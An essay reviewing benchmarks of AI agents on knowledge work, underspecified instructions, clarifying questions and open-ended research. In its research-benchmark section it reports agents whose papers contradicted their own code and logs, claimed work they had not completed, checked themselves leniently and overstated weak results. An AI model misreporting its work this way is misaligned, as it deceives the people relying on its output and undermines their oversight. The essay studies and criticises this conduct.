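Requiring a response to meet every criterion will lower almost any score. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the leader on AA-Briefcase, met every criterion on only 3 per cent of tasks. Newer models can meet similarly strict requirements on some kinds of work, though. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) presents 56 simulated workdays in which an agent must complete all its responsibilities and take no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6 per cent of them, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20 per cent. ORGWorld gives the agent a company handbook, so it leaves less to recognise than KWBench does. Still, KWBench tested models that several later generations have replaced, so its results are a poor guide to what the best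 models can recognise in December 2026.

### Whether different models notice different things

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both passed 26 tasks. Opus 4.6 alone passed another 35, and GPT-5.4 alone passed another 21. Their overlap is

26 ÷ (26 + 35 + 21) = 31.7 per cent

Of the 113 tasks that at least one of the top eight models passed, 44 were passed by only one model and two by all eight. The author infers that each model recognises different kinds of problem, and recommends sending work to several models. The author also argues in the commentary that a noisy gate would have produced a high overlap between models.

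This gets the effect of noise backwards, because noise lowers the overlap. Suppose two identical models each have a 50 per cent chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and no chance on the rest. Both will pass about 25 tasks, and at least one will pass about 75, so their overlap will be about 33 per cent. The author concedes elsewhere that a single scale of ability with measurement noise could explain the low overlap.

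There are hints of a real difference between the models. The tasks that only Opus 4.6 passed tend to involve conflicts of interest visible in raw data, while those that only GPT-5.4 passed tend to involve office politics and standing up to a senior colleague. But each group contains at most about six tasks. Since every model ran three times, comparing runs of the same model could test whether the difference is real. If two runs of Opus 4.6 also overlap by about a third, the low overlap between models is almost no evidence about what each can recognise.

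### Knowing a concept and applying it unprompted

KWBench's most interesting claim is that models know the concepts they fail to use. The author reports that models can define the relevant ideas and solve signalling problems when asked, but treat other people as cooperative unless told otherwise. On 19 tasks, every model scored zero after taking a cooperative approach to an adversarial situation. The author suggests this may happen because training rewards agreeable answers, because most professional writing is cooperative, and because models take a request to draft something as an instruction not to question it. It may also be hard to keep track of what several people are hiding.

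A model can fail to apply a concept even when somebody names it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and used this measure:

potemkin rate = share of questions about a concept that a model answers wrongly, given that it defined the concept correctly

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, yet sometimes couldn't use a concept they had just explained. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a bigger gap in reasoning about other people's mental states. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions that required applying that knowledge. Help in the prompt or further training closed some of the gap.

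So when a model writes a naive plan for the engineer, it may have missed the legal risk, or noticed it but been unable to turn it into sound goals. It may also have noticed the risk and left it to the legal department, which was going to review the plan anyway. The judge reads only the response, so it can't tell which of these happened.

The obvious experiment is to run the same tasks again with a hint about the type of problem. The KWBench paper lists the lack of this experiment as a limitation. Suppose Opus 4.6 passed 28 per cent of tasks without a hint and 70 per cent with one. Failure to recognise the problem would account for those 42 percentage points, and the failures on the remaining 30 per cent of tasks would have some other cause. The hint would need careful wording, because one like "he will blame his colleagues in court" practically states a grading criterion, whereas "Consider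 what each person stands to gain" leaves most of the analysis to the model.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models hints about the patterns in a matrix test, in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid of figures. On average, the hints had no significant effect in any of three versions of the test. This suggests that the models struggled with the reasoning itself, although the study could have missed a small benefit.

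In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) ran a version of the missing experiment with invented puzzles. A program hides a logic puzzle in a stack of letters, receipts and logbook notes, and checks that the puzzle has exactly one solution. In one condition the model gets the question, and in another it is told only to work out what the documents require and then do it. Most of the 25 models did worse without the question, typically by 9 to 20 percentage points and in one case by 37. Claude Opus 5.5 came second at recovering the facts in the documents, but completed only 22 per cent of the tasks when it wasn't given the question.

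Among the exceptions, Grok 4.6 did equally well with and without the question, GPT-6 Sol did 14 points better without it, and GPT-6 Astra completed 80 per cent of the tasks without it and did no better with it. This is good evidence that many models do worse when the question is missing, but that this isn't inevitable. Some of the detailed figures need caution, because Eisner gives GPT-6 Sol's success rate without the question as 75 per cent overall but 95 to 98 per cent at every level of difficulty, and these can't both be right.

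EnigmaForge is also easier than KWBench in one respect, because its instructions reveal that there is something to discover, whereas a manager who asks for performance goals implies that the problem is already known. Once a model finds the puzzle in EnigmaForge, it has a well-structured problem with a provable answer.

### Whether everyone can agree on a bad outcome

KWBench's answers have no such proof. The author chose the correct reading of each situation. At least three language models, from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families, drafted criteria from the author's notes, and the author alone made the final selection. The benchmark also tested models from all three families. Using several models to draft criteria reduces the chance that one model's blind spot shapes the rubric, but it doesn't independently check the author's reading.

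KWBench's main defence is that people can agree that an outcome would be bad without agreeing on the ideal answer. Two managers might write quite different plans for the engineer, but both would want to avoid one that fails in court. The rubric's criteria therefore cover known ways to fail, as a pilot's checklist does. The errors are predicted before any model is tested, so nobody can adjust the criteria afterwards to favour a particular model.

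This is a clever way to grade work without an answer key, and it is fairer to unusual solutions than comparing each response with a reference answer. It works best when the predicted harm is certain to follow. In the football task, the model has to schedule the last round of matches. The doomed team's match must be played at the same time as the others because its result can decide which rival stays up. If the doomed team wins, three teams finish level, the league applies a different tie-breaking method, and a different rival survives. This is easy to overlook because the doomed team goes down either way, but anyone can check it from the table and the rules.

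The defence covers only part of the rubric. Only 28 per cent of the 1,131 mandatory criteria explicitly test whether the response avoids a trap. Another 15 per cent require an explanation of why something fails, and about 20 per cent are the checks on easy facts. Many of the others require a particular recommendation, so a response can avoid the predicted disaster and still score zero.

One task describes a company with 50 employees and six months of money left. It can save $328,000 a month either by cutting everyone's pay by 40 per cent or by making some people redundant. Forty-two employees have signed a petition for the pay cut, and the company has a "Family First" culture. To pass, a response must choose redundancies and explain that a pay cut would drive away the people who can most easily find other jobs. It must also treat the eight missing signatures as a signal that those employees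 may be the most valuable.

The worry about losing good staff is reasonable, but redundancies can drive away good staff too, and the eight may have been on holiday. A chief executive might also give considerable weight to the workforce's clear wish to share the loss. KWBench would record a failure of recognition, even though the chief executive had noticed everything in the file and framed the decision differently.

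Even the engineer's plan is open to dispute. Colleagues are leaving because of how he treats them, yet most of the obvious goals about his conduct would violate a mandatory criterion, so a plan can pass while doing little for the team. One good-to-have criterion gives credit for stating that the plan's true purpose is to create a legally undeniable record, with no expectation that he will reform. If his lawyer obtained that statement, it could suggest that the plan was a pretext, which is close to the outcome the rubric is meant to prevent. The predicted harm is still plausible, but an employment lawyer might well identify different traps.

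The commentary's author accepts that KWBench tests the kind of thinking that separates a senior practitioner from a competent junior. That may be true, but no senior practitioners have taken the test, and the author acknowledges that without their scores nobody knows whether a pass rate of 27.9 per cent is poor.

Other benchmarks test recognition where the correct reading is less open to dispute than whether an engineer is planning a lawsuit. *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation* (Deng, 2026) uses 1,013 examples from textbooks and a case library. A model reads an informal brief and has to identify which of 85 types of statistical problem it presents. The best model reached 72.0 per cent. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes more than 8,000 questions in which people ask for help with the wrong thing. In one, a person wants to thicken frosting that keeps sliding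 off cupcakes, but it slides off because the cupcakes are too warm.

A human baseline for KWBench could test both the experts and the answer key. The author could give the engineer's file to 20 experienced managers and employment lawyers, ask each to draft the goals, and then ask what they thought the situation was. If 18 saw a lawsuit coming and avoided peer feedback, a model that did neither would have missed something that experts reliably notice. If they split evenly between protecting the company and repairing the team, the mandatory criteria would penalise half the experts for their priorities.

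## Underspecified instructions and whether agents notice what is missing

KWBench's documents contain the facts a model needs to recognise the problem. In other tests, the tester takes a task with a known solution, deletes part of the instructions or makes it vague, and compares the agent's results on the two versions. If the agent succeeds with the original instructions and fails with the altered ones, the missing information is the likely cause.

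Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, give an example from a simulated software company:

| Version | Instructions, abridged |
|---|---|
| Full | Use the April attendance file and the salary rates to calculate each employee's total earnings. Create a payroll spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". |
| Reduced | Use the April attendance file and the salary rates. Create a payroll spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". |

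According to the answer key, the agent should ask what to calculate. But most payroll clerks would know from the column heading, so a tester can't tell just by reading a reduced task whether the missing words matter. OpenAI's shortened GDPval prompts had a related weakness because they left out several kinds of information at once.

### Finding the one missing fact

The cleanest version of the method uses puzzles that lack exactly one fact. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, give this example: Janet had some eggs and ate one, so how many does she have now? In symbols,

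eggs now = eggs at the start − eggs eaten, with eggs eaten = 1

Nobody can solve the problem about Janet's eggs without knowing how many she started with. The model chooses a question from a list, and a program can check whether the answer would settle the problem. If *s* of the *n* questions would settle it, random guessing takes (*n* + 1) ÷ (*s* + 1) tries on average to find one. The egg problem lists three questions, one of which is right, so random guessing takes an average of two tries.

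The leading models of early 2025 chose the right question from a list more than 80 per cent of the time in school mathematics, but less than half the time in logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete problem. Those models are long out of date, but the result is still a good reason to test choosing questions separately from solving problems. The list also makes the task easier than real work, where nobody supplies the candidate questions.

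### AM-Bench's six conditions

In October 2026, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues) applied the method to 48 practical computer tasks. It separated three kinds of information: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) and the constraints on what the agent may do. For each kind, it included one version of the task that made the information ambiguous and another that left it out.

They scored completion and compliance separately, and a run succeeded only if it passed both:

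success = completion × compliance, where each is 1 or 0

The table gives an example of each condition and the results in per cent, averaged over all the agents.

| Condition | Example | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | Count the lines in a file and submit the number | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | Pick a "suitable summary" of the file | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
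| Goal missing | The request names the file but not what to do with it | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context ambiguous | Write a sales report from the "available" sources | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | The request also omits how to submit the report | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraint ambiguous | Schedule a meeting without opening "clearly" secret material | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
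| Constraint missing | The request omits the ban on protected files | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Even when the goal was missing, agents asked for clarification in fewer than a third of runs, though those that didn't ask did not always proceed with the task. Huang and colleagues examined 141 such runs for one combination of model and software. In 112 of them, the agent neither finished nor broke a rule, but it asked for help in only 55 of those 112.

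The zero for missing constraints is weak evidence of recklessness, because the scorer applied the original restrictions even though the agent had never seen them. In the meeting task, the reduced request also told the agent to use any validation material that appeared useful, and the tool's description no longer warned that this material contained protected credentials, so an agent that followed the request failed. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it kept a warning about secret material, which gave the agent something to ask about.

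Agents that asked got no reply, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much an answer would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that included a request with the same agent's average on the full task:

estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

Here *C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *J* is its actual result, and *F* is its average success with full instructions. This adjustment raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. The estimate is generous, since it assumes the user knows the answer and it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

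### Models and the software around them

Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools. The averages below, in per cent, show that results with full instructions poorly predicted results with reduced ones.

| Model or harness | Success, full instructions | Success, reduced instructions | Asked, reduced instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
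| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 17.0 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82 | 24.8 | 15.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69 | 23.7 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| Codex (harness) | 81 | 22.2 | 10.7 |
| NanoBot (harness) | 80 | 16.2 | 9.5 |
| NullClaw (harness) | 76 | 19.9 | 26.6 |
| OpenClaw (harness) | 69 | 20.7 | 8.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3 per cent of its reduced runs in NullClaw and 3.0 per cent in OpenClaw. So it makes little sense to describe a model as one that asks questions unless we also name the software it runs in. Speed also explains some of the differences in success. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5 per cent of its reduced runs.

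### Confirming that a gap matters

The payroll example showed that deleting words may not create a real gap. Pu and colleagues deal with this by having agents attempt each reduced task:

1. A language model divides the full instructions into pieces. It rates how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, each as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. It ranks the pieces by harm × (1 − guessability). The name of a required output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
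3. It rewrites the instructions without one or two of the pieces.
4. Agents try the reduced task several times, and the results determine its class.

A gap is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and "benign" if the agent reliably succeeds. Sometimes deleting information creates a different task. If the ages are deleted from a request for users aged 18 to 34, an agent can reasonably list every user. A model judge helps to find and remove these cases. Of 233 office tasks with information deleted, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 had become different tasks.

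These trials improve on judging by eye, but whether a missing detail counts as "critical" still depends on the agent and the scorer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 per cent of the tasks classed as outcome-critical in one set of software repairs, without asking anyone for clarification. Another task originally specified an exact shade of sky blue for a spreadsheet's headings. With the shade removed, an agent may choose a suitable blue and still fail the check, though many real users wouldn't care.

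The final benchmark has 285 tasks from three existing benchmarks, with information removed from the instructions. The agents could question a simulated user, who had the original instructions and answered only about the missing information. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 per cent of the outcome-critical tasks in MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, when it could not question the user, and 70 per cent when it could. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked.

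Agents varied widely in how often they asked the user questions. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of its attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 11 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash never. Access to the user raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69 to 91 per cent, while Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 79 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash at about 72 per cent. Guessing therefore often worked, largely because about a third of these tasks had benign gaps. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from access to the user, but Sonnet 4.5 gained more per question (0.17 points, against 0.07 for GPT-5.2).

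Newer models have replaced all of these. The asking rates are also hard to compare with AM-Bench's because Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking the user, which itself suggests that questions are welcome.

The two benchmarks also give opposite results on which kind of gap is worse. Huang and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. Pu and colleagues found the reverse in their office tasks, where an agent solved 29.6 per cent of tasks when information was deleted and 19.2 per cent when it was replaced with vague wording such as "the file". They suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident assumptions, while an obvious omission may prompt a question. The benchmarks define the two kinds differently, and AM-Bench's "missing" versions often remove more information than its "ambiguous" ones, so neither result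 settles which kind is worse.

### Which questions are worth asking

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) studied which questions help when someone reports a bug. When they removed information from reports in SWE-bench Verified, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent over 700 reduced reports.

Shapley values estimate how much each kind of information contributes to success across different combinations. Error information, such as the message a program gives when it crashes, had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to make the repair (0.098). The margins of error overlap, so this order is only suggestive.

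Vijayvargiya and colleagues also conclude that people tend to omit information that matters less, but their figures on this are inconsistent. In their table, 65 per cent of 112 badly underspecified reports lacked error information and 33 per cent lacked the expected behaviour, while their discussion reverses the two percentages. If the table is right, people most often leave out error information, which is also the most useful kind.

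The user also has to be able to answer the question. Someone who reports a fault can probably say which version of Python they use, but not in what order the program's internal components run. The questions that users could answer tended to ask for something visible, a precise value, a small example or the result of a simple action.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model called CLARITI to ask relevant, answerable questions, and compared it with other models on 250 reports:

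| Who asked the questions | Reports solved | Questions per report | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI solved only three more reports than GPT-5, so its advantage is needing fewer questions. By these figures, it got about one useful answer per report (3.0 × 0.37 = 1.1), which was enough to close most of the gap.

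Without the training reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4 per cent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as proof that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-5 nano's questions led to 29.6 per cent success even though the same share of them, 34 per cent, were answerable.

In this study, GPT-5 simulated the user with access to the full report, and a question counted as "answerable" if the report contained the answer. Real users might run a test and share new information, or might not know what their own report meant.

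### The cost of asking

Too many questions waste the user's time, and too few leave the agent working on the wrong assumptions. Suppose an agent preparing the payroll doesn't know whether to include overtime. Let *p* be the chance that its best guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, *c* the cost of asking and *q* the chance that the user can answer. If the agent falls back on its guess when the user doesn't know, then

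expected cost of guessing = (1 − *p*) × *L*

expected cost of asking = *c* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) × *L*

Asking is better when *q* × (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose redoing the payroll takes 120 minutes and a question takes 10 minutes of the manager's time.

| Situation | Cost of guessing | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 80% likely to be right, manager certain to know | 24 minutes | 10 minutes | Ask |
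| Guess 95% likely to be right, manager certain to know | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | Guess |
| Guess 80% likely to be right, manager 37% likely to know | 24 minutes | 25 minutes | Guess |

If the wrong amounts would go straight into people's bank accounts, *L* might be 2,000 minutes of complaints and corrections. Asking would then be better even in the second case, because a 5 per cent chance of that loss averages out to 100 minutes. Besides the manager's time, Pu and colleagues count two other downsides of asking, which are the delay while the agent waits and the trust it loses by asking too often.

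One experiment tested whether agents consider the burden their questions place on the user by giving Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of that user. It asked 124 questions over 300 attempts when the user was a busy executive, and 266 when the user was a supervisor waiting to help. Compared with having no user, its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 percentage points with the executive and 25.6 with the supervisor. The executive's 124 questions therefore gained the equivalent of 0.40 of a finished task each (0.167 × 300 ÷ 124), and the supervisor's 142 extra questions gained about 0.19 each. On these rough figures, the extra questions were worth asking only if the burden of answering each one was less than about a fifth of the value of a finished task.

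This calculation helps only with gaps the agent has noticed. An agent that doesn't suspect a restriction in effect sets *p* close to 1 and carries on, which may be why so few agents in AM-Bench asked about constraints.

### Preferences that come out gradually

In the tests so far, the user knows the full instructions and can supply the missing part when asked. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a traveller who begins with a vague request and gives hints as the conversation goes on. A traveller who wants a direct flight might say they keep a packed schedule and like to spend little time in transit. The agent has to ask about preferences, interpret the hints, search a database and choose a flight, hotel or other option. The best option scores 1, any other option that fits every preference scores 0.8, and anything else scores 0.

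The mid-2025 models that Qian and colleagues tested did badly when they could choose only one option for each part of the trip. Typically 4 of the 19 options were acceptable, so a random choice would have worked about 21 per cent of the time, and several of the weaker models did no better. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences, 34 per cent, but scored 0.31, so learning what the traveller wanted was not enough to choose the right option. Many models guessed early instead of asking.

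Although Qian and colleagues describe the traveller's goals as evolving, the program fixes every preference before the conversation starts, and only the agent's knowledge changes. By contrast, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a user study from February 2026, found that participants changed their minds while an agent was working and had personal standards for what was good enough. The study also found that where several answers were reasonable, the benchmark tended to accept whichever took the least effort. For a question about shipping prices, the accepted answer assumed a non-residential address, because a residential one would have meant ticking a box.

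*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark in which simulated users may switch to a different goal partway through without fully announcing it, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider. The users also have limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more. When too little is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

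Zhang and colleagues test whether an agent can adapt when a client switches from one definite goal to another. This is much closer to working with a real client, but the new goal still comes from a prepared set of tasks with checkable answers.

### When the client has no goal yet

All these tests hide a goal or some other fact that the tester already knows. The high street case has no intended result to hide, so the council may be unable to say what would count as success. If so, *q* in the cost calculation would be close to zero for the most important question, and nobody could estimate *L* without first choosing a goal.

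Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of a user who asks for a personal essay, dislikes the draft and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind, but the user doesn't know. The user has to read one version that is too intimate and another that is too distant before realising that the essay should be revealing but restrained. Kim and colleagues connect this with the co-evolution of problem and solution that Dorst and Cross saw in designers.

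Researchers built a simulated user to train and test models on uncovering wishes that a user can't yet state. The simulated user's wishes form a tree from broad to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. At first it can state only the broad ones. It can state a more specific wish once the assistant asks directly about it or shows something that satisfies it. The main score is the share of wishes the assistant uncovers.

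Prompting a Llama model to help users discover what they wanted lowered its score on a drawing task from 45.6 to 40.0 per cent, because it mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer. A Qwen model with the same prompt offered concrete options, and its creative writing score rose from 35.2 to 39.0 per cent. In a separate study, 75 people who worked with anonymised models were more satisfied with the specially trained one and finished sooner. This is useful evidence from real users, although their writing tasks were short.

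But even here the answer exists in advance, because a language model builds each tree by working backwards from a finished story, article or drawing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how people discover goals, not how they construct them. Their assistant can bring out only wishes that the simulated user was already disposed to have. When a real client has no firm wishes, an assistant that offers options may also influence which goal the client adopts. A score that counts discovered wishes doesn't measure whether that influence was good.

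Still, framing a problem requires eliciting what the client does know, and testers can score this objectively because the questions have definite answers. A consultant who never asked the council about its budget, legal powers or previous attempts would probably frame the high street problem badly, whatever goal the council eventually chose. A low score on a well-made test of elicitation is therefore good evidence that an agent isn't ready for such work. A high score is weaker evidence that it is ready, because an agent could collect every fact and still accept "fill the empty shops" as the goal without question.

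A tester could build this into a high-street task by simulating a council that has no settled goal and holds twenty facts it reveals only if asked. A program could count how many of the relevant facts the agent obtained and how many questions it asked. Judges would still have to assess what the agent did when it learned that the council didn't know what it wanted, such as whether it offered real alternatives or chose a goal itself without saying so.

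## Open research problems and work whose result nobody knows

A tester who deletes a line from a request can still check the agent's work against the original request. Research has no such original, because people do it to learn something nobody knows yet. But research is still easy to grade when the question is fixed and a program can recognise an answer, even if nobody knew the answer beforehand.

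The Riemann hypothesis, a statement connected with how prime numbers are distributed, was a question of this kind. Yates (2026) dates it to 1859 in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it while working with the company's model Claude. His proof is 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. It is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

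Nobody had to read Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to know that it was correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof. One of these programs took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

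Two months earlier, OpenAI had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had posed the problem in 2000. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents found a case in which the equations break down. Smithsonian Magazine says that at its simplest the problem is a yes-or-no question. Both problems were extremely hard, but anyone who doubted an answer could run a definite test.

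Choosing a research question is a different task from answering it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *First Proof* that most of the important parts of modern mathematical research involve "figuring out what the question actually is" and developing a framework for answering it. For example, Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture only after Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Hamilton had invented a way to describe how they change.

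Abouzaid and colleagues deliberately leave the work of coming up with questions out of their test. They chose ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, but whose answers they had not published. They kept only questions that an AI system could restate after reading a page or less. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal round with four AI systems, in which mathematicians again supplied the statements. If a tester had asked a machine in 1859 for a question that would merit more than 160 years of work, no proof checker could have graded its suggestions.

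### Fifteen directions that nobody had pursued

Even after someone has chosen a research question, there is usually no proof checker to verify the answer unless the question is mathematical. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) got around this by asking scientists to say in advance what a good answer would have to include. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to test whether an effect in colour perception follows the eye's separate types of colour receptor.

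The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a specification. The specification gives the direction, what the agent must keep fixed, what it may vary, the scientist's conditions for success, the files to submit and the rules of conduct. The agent writes a follow-up paper and submits it with its code and logs. It has no time limit, and the testers restart it up to five times if it stops before finishing.

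Two rubrics determine the grade. The direction rubric turns the scientist's conditions into specific questions about the paper and its files. The integrity rubric covers faults that would make any paper untrustworthy, such as a number that matches nothing in the logs. Claude Opus 5 drafted both from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits to the drafts and specifications. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times, and an item counted as passed if at least three judgements agreed. The score works like this:

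pass on a condition = 1 if the submission passes every rubric item for it, and 0 otherwise

valid = pass on integrity × pass on completeness × pass on the scientist's success conditions

score = valid submissions ÷ all submissions

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, and every agent scored zero.

| Agent's model | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Papers passing on integrity | Papers passing on completeness | Papers passing on success conditions |
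|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other models | 54–67% | 44–71% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The integrity failures are the most worrying result. Of the 135 papers, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some of this looks like careless checking. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs against the faulty schedule, so the program reported all 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking of this sort in 58.

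The zeros for the success conditions are harder to interpret because a good paper will fail under the strict rule for a single lapse, as it would under KWBench's gate. When Lee and colleagues required only 90 per cent of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the success conditions on 4 of the 15 problems.

Nobody knows whether a person could meet these targets either. One direction calls for a method that reconstructs functions faster than two existing methods, and a competent scientist might try for months and fail. Of the 135 papers, 83 missed a scientific target, and some of those targets may be out of reach. That doesn't excuse the integrity failures, since an agent could honestly report that its method did not beat the existing ones. The choice of judge doesn't explain the zeros either, because GPT-6 Astra may have favoured its own papers, which came first, but still failed all of them.

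Lee and colleagues point out that the specification states every condition in both rubrics, so the difficulty lies in carrying out the direction, not in guessing hidden requirements. KWBench, by contrast, hides what the model must notice. Disclosing the conditions makes the test fairer and rules out low scores caused by misjudging what the grader wants. But it also means the scientists did most of the framing, by choosing the paper to extend, the question to ask and the conditions for an answer.

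The agent still does some of the framing, since about half the directions are exploratory and it has to decide which experiment would answer the question. But it can't decide that the question is a poor one. Lee and colleagues treat adopting a narrower objective without permission as a fault, though they concede that such changes can be reasonable in research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, with no list of conditions to meet. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission, and gave overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

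The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. So these agents could find a plausible approach, but they judged badly what evidence would settle the question. The specifications in *Into the Unknown* largely state what evidence is needed.

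Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, but both models now have successors.

### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

The quickest way to grade a research idea proposed by an AI is to ask experts whether it looks good. Two experiments at Stanford tested how far to trust the experts' answers. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, wrote ideas and reviewed both human and AI ideas without knowing which came from people. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the language model generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked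 the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated the model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from experts and 24 from the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ideas were assigned at random within topics each researcher had chosen, so that nobody could pick the most promising one. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. A new group of 58 reviewers graded the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10, with changes calculated before rounding.

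| | Experts' ideas: on paper | After the work | Change | Model's ideas: on paper | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The model's ideas lost significantly more than the experts' ideas on all four measures. They also finished lower on all four, but that difference is statistically significant on most measures only if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, and on none if each idea counts once. Counting by idea is safer because four or five reviews of one paper aren't independent evidence about whether the model or the experts had better ideas. The study therefore shows that the model's early lead disappeared, but not that the experts' ideas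 were better.

According to Si and colleagues, the drop occurred because reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of finished projects saw the results and noticed missing comparisons, poor measures and high computing costs. One of the model's ideas had excited reviewers because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a model judge to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human checks. Six of the model's ideas lost a human study in this way, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

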